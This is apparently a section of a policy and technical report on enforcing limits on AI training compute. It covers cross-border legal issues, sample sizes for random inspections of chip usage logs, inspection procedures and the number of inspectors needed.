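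Malaysia has good reason to cooperate with US AI chip rules. Its data-center industry has attracted nearly $100 billion in investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). But Malaysia's position that data centers must comply doesn't by itself authorise an operator to send a customer's records to Washington.

Singapore has used its own criminal law in a chip case. In February 2025, prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled server suppliers about who would use the equipment. Such a case gives police a reason to seize records even where Singapore doesn't enforce the US rule.

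Several laws could block or delay a transfer. Malaysia and Singapore both restrict sending personal data abroad. Chip serial numbers and hours of use are unlikely to count as personal data, but a training transcript may contain a lot of it. If the data came from a company in the EU, Article 48 of the EU's data-protection regulation generally requires a foreign order to be based on an international agreement. China's Data Security Law prohibits organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign law-enforcement agencies without approval. The law wouldn't clearly cover a log in Johor, but it could cover a transcript that the parent company keeps in Shanghai.

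The operator also owes its customer confidentiality under their contract. Such contracts usually allow disclosure when the law requires it, but a letter from a foreign agency may not qualify. An order from a Malaysian or Singaporean court is safer for the operator but could take months, so the first request should be to suspend deletion of the log.

An archive may be subject to the law of a country other than the one where it is stored. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can order American cloud companies to produce data they control, even if the server is abroad. If the Singaporean company kept its archive with Amazon, a US court might order Amazon to produce it without asking Malaysia. With the key shares in Singapore and Malaysia, Amazon could hand over only encrypted records.

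The operator can avoid most of these conflicts by settling the terms before it rents out any chips. The customer would agree in the contract that a named authority may inspect its usage records. A Malaysian official could then read the log in Johor and tell the US bureau only the largest number of chips the customer had used at once, so no transcript would have to leave Malaysia. The US might want its own officials present at some of the readings, and Malaysia would have to agree to that.

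Consent in advance has a precedent in the Validated End User programme, which approves foreign recipients beforehand. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended the programme to data centers. It has long included on-site reviews by US officials, so recipients and their governments know about the visits before the goods arrive.

### Operators' objections

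Operators have good reasons to resist giving outsiders their records. Hourly readings would help competitors, since they reveal much more than the cluster sizes that developers sometimes announce. If the developer's shares trade publicly, an auditor's employee could also trade on signs of a coming model. Hash-first upload removes most of this risk, and auditors can ban their staff from trading the shares or moving straight to a competitor.

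A cloud company's records also describe its customers' business. The company can replace each customer's name with a random code and keep the list matching codes to names. An auditor could then add up each customer's chip-days and ask for a name only when a total looked suspicious. This is weak protection for a very large customer, whose usage pattern might identify it anyway.

Copyright holders who want an operator's transcripts for a lawsuit could also ask a court to order the auditor to hand over evidence. An auditor that holds only hashes has little to give them. A law could bar the use of audit records in unrelated cases, as some aviation laws do for parts of accident investigations. Copyright holders would probably object if the law also protected documents that the operator would have kept even without audits.

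Divided keys and trusted clusters do less to reassure an operator that fears a foreign government. A regulator that can lawfully demand decryption may belong to a country whose companies compete with the operator. A key divided between two US agencies would not protect the Singaporean company. The company would need at least one of the required shares to stay with an institution that the US government can't give orders to.

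## Calculating how many chips to inspect

An auditor needs to read the logs of only a small random sample of chips to catch a large forbidden run, because finding one chip used in the run is enough to expose it. For the example fleet, inspecting six chips a month gives a 90 percent chance of catching the run within its 90 days. Catching smaller runs requires much larger samples, and sampling listed chips cannot reveal a run on unlisted ones.

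### Deriving the sample size

A chip can expose the run only if it took part and its log holds a snapshot from the latest monitoring period.

Let q be the share of the fleet that took part. With 12,900 chips out of 100,000, q is 0.129.

Let f be the average number of snapshots per chip per day, and Tm the monitoring period in days. Snapshots happen at random moments, so a chip takes none in the whole period with probability e^(−f × Tm). The chance that it takes at least one is:

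w = 1 − e^(−f × Tm)

With one snapshot every ten days on average and a 30-day period, w = 1 − e^(−3) = 0.95.

A chip drawn at random from the fleet therefore exposes the run with probability q × w = 0.1226. If the auditor draws s chips in each of n rounds, all of them miss with probability (1 − qw)^(sn). The chance P of at least one hit is:

P = 1 − (1 − qw)^(sn)

Solving for s gives:

s = ln(1 − P) ÷ (n × ln(1 − qw))

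A 90 percent chance of detection over three monthly rounds requires s = ln(0.1) ÷ (3 × ln(0.8774)) = 5.9 chips per round, which rounds up to six. That makes 18 chips in all, or about one in every 5,600 in the fleet, and gives a 90.5 percent chance of detection.

Nuclear inspectors use the same reasoning. A training example in *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017) describes a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies, each containing 5.2 kg of uranium-235. Someone who wanted 75 kg, the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb, would have to replace 15 assemblies with dummies. The inspectors check five assemblies to have at least a 50 percent chance of finding a dummy. The formula gives the same number, since checking five gives a 56 percent chance and checking four gives 48 percent.

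The formula assumes that the auditor could draw the same chip twice. Real inspectors don't, so their chance of detecting a violation is slightly higher than the formula predicts. The difference hardly matters when the sample is a tiny part of the fleet. Even for nuclear stocks, where samples are often a larger share, *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that the IAEA's approximation gives sample sizes at most three items too large.

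### Shavit's sample sizes

When qw is small, ln(1 − qw) is close to −qw, and the size of the run can replace q and n:

s ≈ −ln(1 − P) × (C × r × Tm) ÷ (H × w)

Here C is the number of chips in the fleet, r is the FLOP one chip does in a day, and H is the FLOP the forbidden training requires. The term in brackets is the FLOP the whole fleet can do in one monitoring period.

Shavit's appendix has small errors in the steps leading to Equation 1, but this formula reproduces the sample sizes in the paper's table. For a fleet of 100,000 chips, Shavit gives about 60 samples a year for a training run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, and 24,300 a year for a run the size of GPT-3's, OpenAI's language model from 2020. The formula gives 5 and 2,026 samples a month, or 60 and 24,312 a year.

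Halving the size of a training run doubles the number of chips the auditor must inspect to find it. A run the size of GPT-3's takes about 3,600 chip-days, so 120 chips could finish it in a month. To find it, the auditor would have to inspect the equivalent of a quarter of the fleet every year. Enforcing rules about the largest models therefore takes far fewer random inspections than enforcing rules about small ones.

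### What changes the number

Each row below changes one thing in the example, and the run still lasts 90 days.

| Case | Chips to inspect each month |
|---|---|
| Example fleet, 90 percent detection | 6 |
| 95 percent detection | 8 |
| 99 percent detection | 12 |
| Forbidden run of 10^25 FLOP | 63 |
| Forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP | 626 |
| Fleet of one million chips | 63 |
| Chips at 40 percent of their full rate | 3 |
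| Chips three times as fast | 19 |
| One snapshot every 30 days on average | 10 |
| One snapshot every 100 days on average | 23 |
| Log reaches back only 7 days | 12 |

More frequent snapshots would barely help. Daily snapshots would raise w from 0.95 to almost exactly 1, but the auditor would still need to inspect six chips. Raising the detection goal requires relatively few extra chips, because each one cuts the operator's chance of escaping detection by the same proportion.

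The target chance of detection should depend on what the operator stands to gain. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) uses a result from inspection theory that a rational operator cheats only if the chance of being caught is below gain ÷ (gain + penalty). If a forbidden model is worth nine times the penalty, deterring cheating takes a 90 percent chance of detection. The IAEA also aims for 90 percent when it checks plutonium and highly enriched uranium. According to Geist's course, it accepts 50 percent for material that needs further processing before it could be used in a weapon.

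If the log overwrites its entries within the monitoring period, the number of days it covers replaces Tm in the formula for w. If it covers seven days, w falls to 0.50 and the sample doubles.

An operator who can flood the log with restart messages can erase every snapshot older than 43 hours. If the operator also knows the inspection date and pauses the run two days before it, no snapshots of the run will remain, so w is zero and no sample is large enough to detect the run. The system therefore needs unpredictable inspection dates as well as separate memory for snapshots.

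Keeping snapshots for longer reduces the number of chips the auditor has to inspect each month. If snapshots last 180 days and monthly inspections continue for three months after the run ends, the auditor has six chances to find the run instead of three. Inspecting three chips a month would then be enough, but the auditor might not find the run until three months after it ended.

### Fewer chips for longer, or more chips for less time

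The operator can spread the 1.16 million chip-days over fewer chips and a longer run. Using fewer chips lowers q, but the longer run gives the auditor more rounds, and the two effects nearly cancel. Shavit finds that stretching a run this way lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 percent. On the example fleet with six inspections a month, the chance falls from 90.5 percent for a 90-day run to 89.4 percent for a 360-day run, and never falls below 89 percent however long the run lasts.

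The loss can be slightly larger if the auditor plans for a short run. Inspecting five chips would catch a 30-day run on 38,600 chips with almost 90 percent probability, but an operator could reduce that to 84 percent by stretching the run. The short formula avoids this problem because it assumes the longest possible run. It gives 6.3 for the example fleet, so an auditor who doesn't know how long the run will last should inspect seven chips a month.

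A training run is also worth continuing for only a limited time, because a run started later with better hardware and methods will overtake it. Parshall and Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, use a model in which this limit is about four and a half months at today's rate of progress. Under a treaty that slowed AI development, the limit would be about two years.

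Using more chips for less time helps the auditor. Suppose each participating chip works t days in a monitoring period. The total work is fixed, so the number of participating chips is proportional to 1/t, and the number holding a snapshot is proportional to:

(1 − e^(−f × t)) ÷ t

This falls as t rises, so it is lowest when every chip works for the whole period. The reason is that a second snapshot on the same chip adds nothing, because one is enough to expose the run. An operator wants the snapshots to pile up on as few chips as possible, and spreading the work does the reverse:

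| One month's work for the run | Chips with a snapshot | Detection if repeated for three months |
|---|---|---|
| 12,900 chips for 30 days | 12,300 | 90.5 percent |
| 38,700 chips for 10 days | 24,500 | 99.4 percent |
| 100,000 chips for 3.9 days | 32,100 | 99.9 percent |

### Why the run has to reach twice the limit

When a rule limits the size of a run, H in the formula counts only the work done beyond the limit, because snapshots from before that point don't prove a violation. The sample size is calculated with H equal to the limit, which requires the run to reach twice the limit.

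Below that size, the chance of proof is lower. Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP, the run uses 12,900 chips throughout, and the auditor inspects six chips every 30 days after the run crosses the limit, reading only the last month of each log:

- A run that stops at 1.1 times the limit spends 9 days above it, and the chance of proof is 38 percent.
- A run that stops at 1.5 times the limit spends 45 days above it, and the chance is 76 percent.
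- A run that reaches twice the limit spends 90 days above it, and the chance is 90.5 percent.

Even a snapshot taken before a training run crosses the limit shows that the run exists. The operator then has to produce a transcript for it, and the auditor can ask where the training stopped and watch for later snapshots of the same model. But if the operator says the run ended at 0.9 times the limit, the auditor can't disprove that from the snapshot alone.

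### Drawing the sample so that nobody can steer it

The formula assumes that every chip on the list has the same chance of selection. An operator who can influence or repeat the draw can easily defeat the inspection. In each monthly round of the example, a sample of six chips has a 46 percent chance of missing the run. An operator who could secretly draw five samples each month and present the most convenient one would have an 86 percent chance of escaping detection in all three rounds.

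If the auditor draws the sample alone, the operator has to trust that the auditor isn't picking chips to learn about a particular customer. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, describe a procedure that requires neither side to trust the other. Applied to a chip registry, it would work like this:

1. The registry's keeper hashes each entry and registers the signed list of hashes with several independent servers.
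2. A public beacon, run jointly by many organisations, publishes a new random number every three seconds.
3. The number published two rounds after the keeper signs the list determines which chips the auditor inspects.
4. Each server signs a receipt, so that anyone can check later that the inspected chips are the ones the random number selected from the list.

If enough of the beacon's members and at least one of the required servers are honest, nobody knows the random number when the list becomes final. To prevent repeated draws, each list has a name agreed in advance, such as "March 2027", and an honest server accepts only one list under each name. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly samples records the operator has already committed to.

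A public draw also lets the operator see which chips will be inspected and tamper with them first. The auditor should therefore draw the serial numbers after its inspectors have entered the building. It has to choose the sites earlier because inspectors need time to travel. It can keep that choice secret by combining the number from the public randomness beacon with a secret number of its own, whose hash it registered beforehand. After the visits, it publishes the secret number so that anyone can check the draw.

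### Chips that are not on the list

Karamuk and colleagues point out that their procedure can't show that the list is complete. The sample-size formula can't show this either. If all 12,900 chips of the forbidden run are missing from the registry, the chance of detection is zero whether the auditor inspects six chips or 6,000.

A complete worldwide registry would be hard to build today. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, far more than the 12,900 needed for the forbidden run.

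Inspectors who can enter a building can check the registry for missing chips by picking chips from the racks at random and looking up their serial numbers. If 12.9 percent of the chips in the building are unlisted, a sample of 18 has a 92 percent chance of including at least one of them. A full count is better if there is time. In Geist's example, inspectors measure five fuel assemblies but count all 100.

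Baker and colleagues treat accounting for known data centers and ruling out hidden ones as separate tasks. Sampling from a registry helps only with the first.

### Sampling by site and rack

The chips in one server usually work on the same job, so an inspector who reads all eight chips in a server learns little more than from reading one. The chance of a hit is roughly the chance that the server took part in the run, which is 12.9 percent. Reading one chip from each of eight random servers would raise the chance of a hit to 65 percent.

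This matters because travel costs more than reading another chip. Suppose the example fleet has 20 data centers with 5,000 chips each. The operator could spread the run evenly, with 645 chips at each site, or pack it into three sites, filling two of them and using 2,900 chips at the third. The auditor inspects six chips a month in every case:

| Monthly inspections | Run spread evenly | Run packed into three sites |
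|---|---|---|
| 3 chips at each of 2 sites | 90 percent | 62 percent |
| 2 chips at each of 3 sites | 90 percent | 76 percent |
| 1 chip at each of 6 sites | 90 percent | 93 percent |

Packing a training run into a few buildings is also normal, because it keeps the connections between chips short. The auditor should therefore visit more sites and inspect fewer chips at each.

Statisticians call this cluster sampling, and veterinarians use it to look for disease in livestock. *Preparation for a potential outbreak of bluetongue virus in Ireland* calculates how many cattle to test after a first case. If 5 percent of herds are infected, and 30 percent of the animals in those herds, then testing nine animals in each of 62 herds gives 95 percent confidence of finding the disease. If 30 percent of herds are infected, testing nine animals in each of nine herds is enough. The formula for chips gives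 nearly the same results, 61 herds and nine herds, if q is the share of herds infected and w is the 96 percent chance that testing nine animals finds the disease in an infected herd.

An operator who finds a way to stop the firmware from taking snapshots would use it on all 12,900 chips in the run, which reduces w to zero. The evidence then has to come from the inspector's examination for tampering, and w in the formula becomes the chance that the inspector recognises a participating chip by any means. If inspectors noticed the tampering only half the time, the auditor would need to inspect 12 chips a month instead of six. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), a study of how to search satellites for nuclear warheads, also concludes that, for small samples, only the product of the share inspected and the chance of recognition matters, so more inspections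 can compensate for poor ones. This works only if the misses are independent, and inspectors would probably miss a well-hidden modification every time.

### Fleets with different kinds of chips

In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the fleet into groups, called strata, and draws a separate sample from each. The groups might be sites, chip models or types of customer. Every group then gets some inspections, but the auditor may still have a poor chance of catching a run that uses several groups.

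The IAEA has the same difficulty with nuclear material. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of an invented but realistic enrichment plant that has separate groups of depleted, natural and enriched uranium cylinders. One enriched cylinder holds 80 percent of the amount that the inspectors want to protect. A thief does best by taking nearly all of one enriched cylinder and the remaining 20 percent from the depleted stock. The inspectors then have an 8.8 percent chance of detecting the first theft and a 2.6 percent chance of detecting the second, or 11.2 percent overall. An auditor of chips therefore has to calculate the chance of detection for the whole fleet, assuming that the operator chooses the plan that is least likely to be detected.

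The operator does best to use the fastest chips, because the run then needs fewer of them. Suppose the fleet has 80,000 H100s and 20,000 chips that are three times as fast. The run could fit on 4,300 of the fast chips, or 4.3 percent of the fleet. If every chip is equally likely to be drawn, six draws a month would catch the run only 53 percent of the time, and the auditor would need 19 draws a month.

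Inspectors can correct for this by drawing chips in proportion to their speed, so that a chip three times as fast as an H100 is three times as likely to be selected. The run always takes up 9.2 percent of the fleet's computing power, so each draw has a 9.2 percent chance of selecting a chip used in it, whichever chips the operator uses. Nine draws a month are then enough for a 90 percent chance of detecting the run.

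### Operators who share a run

Several operators could divide a forbidden run between them. Suppose ten companies have 100,000 chips each, and each contributes 1,290 of them to the run. If the auditor inspects six chips a month at each company, the chance of finding a chip used in the run is 20 percent at any particular company but 89 percent across all ten, because the auditor inspects 60 chips a month in total.

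The auditor gets this result only if a hit at one company leads to the others. The replay test should help, because replaying a transcript that leaves out another company's updates won't reproduce the weights those updates changed. The ten companies also need the same auditor, or auditors who share their findings.

Exemptions for small operators are a greater risk. The US rule on remote access sets a threshold of 760 H100s, and seventeen companies with just under that number each could together supply the 12,900 chips. If they were all exempt from inspection, the auditor would never select any of those chips.

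In the extreme case, the auditor treats all the world's chips as one fleet. If all 20.2 million chips were registered and as fast as an H100, finding the forbidden run would take 1,265 inspections a month, or about 15,000 a year. For comparison, Parshall notes that the US workplace-safety agency, OSHA, carries out around 30,000 inspections a year.

### Training spread over many small sites

Ordinary training needs very fast connections because the chips exchange updates after every step. Newer methods, such as Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, let each site train its own copy of the model for several steps before exchanging updates with the others, so an ordinary internet connection can be enough. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that groups of about 5,000 chips might join in one large training run. The 2026 studies consider sites with only 16 chips. One proposed treaty would not require registration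 below that size.

Estimates of how many such sites a run would need differ widely. Rahman calculates that 10^26 FLOP would take 4,706 sites with 16 H100s each, about 75,000 chips in all, working for up to two years at a cost of $3.8 billion. The number is this high mainly because the computation would be only 39 percent as useful as training in one place. Parshall uses a modified version of Rahman's simulator, with connections ten times as fast and no limit on memory, and gets 131 sites with about 2,100 chips in all. Adding the treaty's memory limit raises this to 298 sites.

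Both figures are extrapolations. According to Rahman, the largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 200 times less.

Spreading the chips out doesn't hide them if they are on the registry. Suppose all the chips belong to the example fleet. With Rahman's 75,000 chips, the first chip the auditor inspected would have a 72 percent chance of exposing the run. Parshall's 2,100 chips are harder to find because they are few and work slowly. Six inspections a month would have a 30 percent chance of finding them within three months, 77 percent within a year and 94 percent within two years. The auditor would probably catch the operator before the run ended, but much later than in the original example.

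If the chips are not on the registry, the auditor has to search buildings. Parshall proposes using electricity data to narrow the search. A site with 16 H100s draws about 26 kW around the clock, as much as 20 American homes, and would be easy to notice if it had its own meter. An operator would do better to hide the chips in a business that already uses at least five times as much power. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 sites in the US use enough power.

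The sampling formula works for buildings too. With N possible hosts, S hidden sites and a chance d that a visit to the right building finds the chips, the number of visits needed is:

k = N × (1 − (1 − P)^(1/S)) ÷ d

A 95 percent chance of finding at least one of Parshall's 131 sites within two years requires 2,649 visits a year if every visit to the right building succeeds. If half of those visits fail, it requires about 5,300. The power data can also wrongly rule out some hosts, which would roughly double the number again. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs only 13 sites, so finding one would require 24,112 visits a year even with perfect inspections.

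Larger sites are easier to find because few businesses use enough power to hide them. A single site with 2,048 chips could complete the 10^26 FLOP within two years, but 329 visits a year would be enough to find it. An auditor who doesn't know how large the hidden sites are has to cover every size, which takes about 6,700 visits a year.

These estimates cover only the US and leave out operators who generate their own power off the grid. A registry saves inspectors a lot of work, because finding a run on unlisted chips takes thousands of visits a year, mostly to businesses that have nothing to do with AI, whereas finding one on the example fleet's listed chips takes 72 inspections. Rahman considers a registry especially effective against distributed training, which is less efficient and so requires the operator to obtain more chips. Scher and Thiergart also recommend tracking chips from the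 factory instead of relying on finding secret data centers.

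## Reading and checking the logs of the selected chips

Once the auditor has selected a chip, an inspector has to confirm that it is the right one, read its log and look for signs of tampering. Shavit describes these checks in a few sentences. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sets out a longer procedure for US export checks. The procedure covers documents, serial numbers, photographs and a written report, but not usage logs, because its purpose is to locate the chips.

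There appears to be no public record of a trial in which outside inspectors read usage logs from data-center chips. Site visits themselves are feasible. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but that secure on-chip mechanisms were at least two years away. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, of which seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections, which inspectors can demand at short notice.

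### The inspection step by step

Suppose two inspectors arrive on day 120 at one of the example fleet's data centers, which has 5,000 chips.

| Step | What success establishes | What a failure may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the site in secret and the chip on arrival | Neither side chose the chip | Someone steered the draw, so it doesn't count |
| Give short notice | The operator had little time to prepare | A delay at the gate gave time to alter or move chips |
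| Fix the state of the logs | Later deletions will show | A silent chip is off, broken or absent |
| Match the serial number | The registered chip is still there | Resale, a replica or an unrecorded repair |
| Read the log | The auditor has a copy | Memory failure or deliberate damage |
| Check signatures and sequence numbers | The chip signed the entries and none is missing | Damage, deletion or a stolen key |
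| Compare with earlier uploads | The log has only one history | A restored old copy or a lost upload |
| Examine the hardware | No sign of interference | Tampering or a rough repair |
| Record the result and return the chip | Both sides agree on what the inspectors found | A dispute over the reading |

The notice has to give the operator time to arrange escorts but not to prepare the chips. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country gets at least 12 hours' warning before a challenge inspection team reaches its point of entry. A similar period would suit a data center. With 12 hours' notice, an operator who needs 43 hours to flush old snapshots out of a shared log wouldn't finish in time, and ten technicians who each took half an hour per chip could replace only 240 chips.

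Avellar and Grunewald propose that the company upload its inventory, a map of its racks and the names of the escorts before the visit. A request for these documents would warn the operator of the visit, so the operator should keep current copies on file at all times. US record-keeping rules don't generally require inventory logs, but data centers in the Validated End User programme must keep them and report twice a year.

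On arrival, the inspectors issue a random number, and every chip on the site returns a heartbeat that reflects the current state of its log. The heartbeats from 5,000 chips take up 0.8 MB. The inspectors draw the serial number of the chip they will check only after collecting the heartbeats. If the operator then deletes an entry, the log will no longer match the chip's heartbeat. The operator must leave the selected chip in place, switched on and with the same firmware, until the inspectors reach it.

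The serial number on the label is weak evidence, as a US criminal case from March 2026 suggests. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants sent servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia that had bought about $2.5 billion worth of them. They allegedly set up thousands of non-working replicas for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025, then reused some for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Before the Commerce inspection, which *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December 2025, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas.

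A replica with the right sticker can pass a visual check, but it can't produce a genuine chip's signature on a random number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and then having the powered-on chip prove its identity cryptographically. Inspectors should disconnect the machine from outside networks during this test so that it can't relay the number to a genuine chip elsewhere. They should also check the escorts' credentials, since one of the defendants is said to have posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection.

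After copying the log, the inspectors run checks that a laptop can finish in seconds:

- If one signature fails, someone has altered the entry or the memory is damaged. If all of them fail, the log probably belongs to another chip.
- If a sequence number is missing, an entry has disappeared. This is normal only for entries older than the log's overwriting window.
- If the entry count is lower than in an earlier heartbeat, someone has probably restored an old copy.
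- If the chip's log and the archive hold different signed entries with the same number, the chip has two histories. Correct firmware never produces this, so either the firmware is faulty or altered, or someone else has the signing key.

In the example, the hash from day 41 passes these checks. The auditor can now ask for the matching transcript and test it on the trusted cluster.

Someone who has extracted the signing key can forge a valid-looking log, so inspectors also need to examine the hardware. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) recommends X-ray images, material analysis and electrical tests for critical components, before first use and periodically afterwards. Inspectors would need to compare their images with reference images of an untouched board. Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned chip against its design files as an open research problem. Seals would make tampering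 easier to spot, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* recommends research into seals and cameras for chips already in use.

Ansari cites an auditing framework by Brundage and colleagues whose highest level combines tests that destroy the sample with short-notice visits and continuous monitoring. Brundage and colleagues considered that level not yet feasible.

Marks on a board don't prove tampering, because repair technicians also open cases and replace parts. The inspectors should compare the marks with the repair record and, if they still have doubts, seal the board for a second examination. If they find no tampering, both sides sign a hash of the copied log, so that neither can later present a different version. The inspectors then fit a new seal and the chip goes back into use.

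### Visiting the site or moving the chip

Shavit proposes two ways to inspect the selected chips. An inspector can travel to the data center, which makes sense if several of the chips are there, or the operator can send the chips to a neutral place. Sending them may suit an operator that doesn't want foreign inspectors in its buildings, and the operator can first remove sensitive parts such as disks.

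Avellar and Grunewald propose a version of the second method for export controls. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send a chip by an established courier to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Meeting this deadline is evidence that the chip was already in the country. But the owner would keep the chip for up to two days after it is selected, so to use this method for usage logs, the owner would have to upload a signed entry count and link immediately after selection.

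They expect little disruption, because data centers replace failed chips anyway. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing center that found a replacement rate of about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, the example fleet would replace 450 chips a year, and 72 inspections would increase removals by 16 percent. But a rule covering runs of 10^25 FLOP would require 63 inspections a month, or 756 a year, which is more than the number of ordinary replacements.

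Shavit argued for moving chips on the assumption that they sit in "easily-removable servers". That was only partly true in 2023, when a typical server with eight H100s weighed about 130 kg. In Nvidia's newest design, 72 chips work as one unit in a single rack. Tom's Hardware's *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's engineering superlab* reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin trays are cooled entirely by liquid, while the previous generation used both air and liquid.

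The trays in the Vera Rubin rack still slide out. A central circuit board replaces the traditional cables to speed up assembly and servicing, according to the data-center directory Baxtel. But each tray holds four chips, so the operator has to take four out of service to have one inspected, and a job spread across the whole rack may have to stop.

Switching the tray on somewhere else is harder, because a neutral site would need the right coolant supply and power connection for each generation of hardware. An embassy could compare the serial number on a liquid-cooled tray with its list, but probably couldn't run the stronger cryptographic test. Chipmakers could solve this by adding a low-power mode in which the chip only signs a random number and releases its log. Without such a mode, an inspection room at the edge of the data center is more practical than an embassy. The inspectors would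 watch the tray leave its slot and follow it to the room.

Inspecting by video would avoid both journeys. In one method that Avellar and Grunewald describe, the operator's staff carry a camera through the building and follow the auditor's unscripted instructions, such as holding up a code. This is less reliable than a visit because the footage could be faked with AI, and a camera can't detect most tampering inside a chip. A video check would be a reasonable follow-up after an inspection that found nothing wrong.

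### Reading through the management controller

The server's management controller can already read some of an Nvidia board's health records. If chipmakers let it read the usage log too, inspectors could read the logs of many chips without removing any.

The operator's administrators run the management controller, so they could withhold log entries or supply an old copy of the log. To detect this, the inspector would again have to send each chip a random number and get a heartbeat in reply. With that protection, the management controller is good enough for reading the log.

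Reading the logs through the management controller can't replace the physical examination, because there may be nothing useful in the logs if the operator has tampered with the chips. Inspectors therefore have to physically examine all six chips selected each month, but they could read the logs of the rest of the rack through the controller while they are there.

### How many inspectors it would take

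Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could catch any training run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere within 30 days of its end, with 90 percent probability. The estimate is for 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100 and taking one snapshot every ten days on average. The inspectors would need to make about 232,000 chip inspections a year, and Shavit assumes each can check at least 1,000 chips a year. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

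The number of chips has since grown. With Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier chips, the same method gives:

| Speed of the chips | Size of the forbidden run | Inspections a year | Inspectors at 1,000 chips each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as an H100 | 10^25 FLOP | 154,000 | 154 |
| Three times an H100 | 10^25 FLOP | 463,000 | 463 |
| Three times an H100 | 10^26 FLOP | 46,300 | 46 |

The weakest assumption is that each inspector can read 1,000 chips a year, or four or five every working day. That is plausible if couriers bring the chips to a central laboratory, as Shavit suggests, but much less plausible if inspectors have to travel. The example fleet needs one chip read at each of six sites every month, or 72 visits a year. If two inspectors spend three days on each visit, including travel, the visits take 432 working days a year. That would occupy about two full-time inspectors, who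 would each read an average of 36 chips a year.

Travel is more efficient when inspectors sample more chips at each site. Suppose the world's 20.2 million chips were all as fast as an H100 and were spread across 2,000 data centers. The auditor would have to read the logs of about six chips at each site every month. With the same two inspectors and three days per visit, this would take roughly 650 inspectors, four times the number in the table.

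Permanent inspectors wouldn't have to travel between sites, but having one at each site would require 2,000 people. US meat plants offer a precedent, since they can't slaughter animals unless government inspectors are present. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites this precedent in support of continuous monitoring of data centers.

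### What US officials and Nvidia can check now

The US already inspects exported goods abroad, but on a much smaller scale. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* lists 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, 1,786 of them after shipment. Officers stationed at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88 percent of the checks. The checks cover every kind of controlled product, from aircraft parts to machine tools. Twenty-five fleets like the one in the example would need 1,800 visits a year, almost as many as the bureau makes for all goods.

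The bureau had 585 funded positions in fiscal year 2024, up from 403 in 2013, according to the GAO, Congress's auditing agency. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* reports that Congress raised the bureau's budget by 23 percent for fiscal year 2026. The administration has requested $450 million for 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not close the gap. They suggest that the bureau accredit private auditors to carry out inspections, which it doesn't do now.

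Nvidia also visits customers after shipment, but there seems to be no public figure for how many sites or chips its staff check. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believes people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. Visiting a site to confirm a chip's location is much simpler than reading its log, so these programmes offer experience with access and travel but not with the technical work.

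### Managed access

Managed access lets the operator limit what inspectors see, as long as they can still check what they came to check. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the inspected country cover sensitive equipment, remove papers and log off computers. The country can also have inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of opening the whole building.

In a data center, the operator could cover screens and the racks that the inspectors haven't selected. The inspectors would leave their phones at the entrance, and only the operator's technicians would touch the machines. Avellar and Grunewald want photographs stamped with the time and location, which a military site would probably refuse. The operator could instead check each picture for secrets before it leaves the building, while the inspectors keep a sealed original on site in case of a dispute.

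Inspectors who walk to a rack would still learn some things about the site, such as roughly how large the hall is and what kind of cooling it has. The draft treaty suggests that more sensitive sites could have more automated verification, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security rules for the inspectors who do enter. This is a sensible concession to military secrecy, but it reduces access where a government would most likely hide a forbidden run. If the available methods can't give enough assurance, the treaty requires the operator to switch the chips off, and inspectors or other approved means confirm that they stay off.

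The operator must never be able to exclude a chip from the draw. If it could declare 13 percent of the example fleet too sensitive to inspect, it could hide the whole forbidden run on those chips, just as it could on unlisted ones. When inspectors select a chip in a closed area, the operator should have to bring it out within an agreed time, perhaps two hours, while the inspectors watch the exits.

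It helps to agree on access before the chips arrive, as in the Validated End User programme. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that when a data center applies to that programme, its own government must also give assurances.

### Contesting a reading

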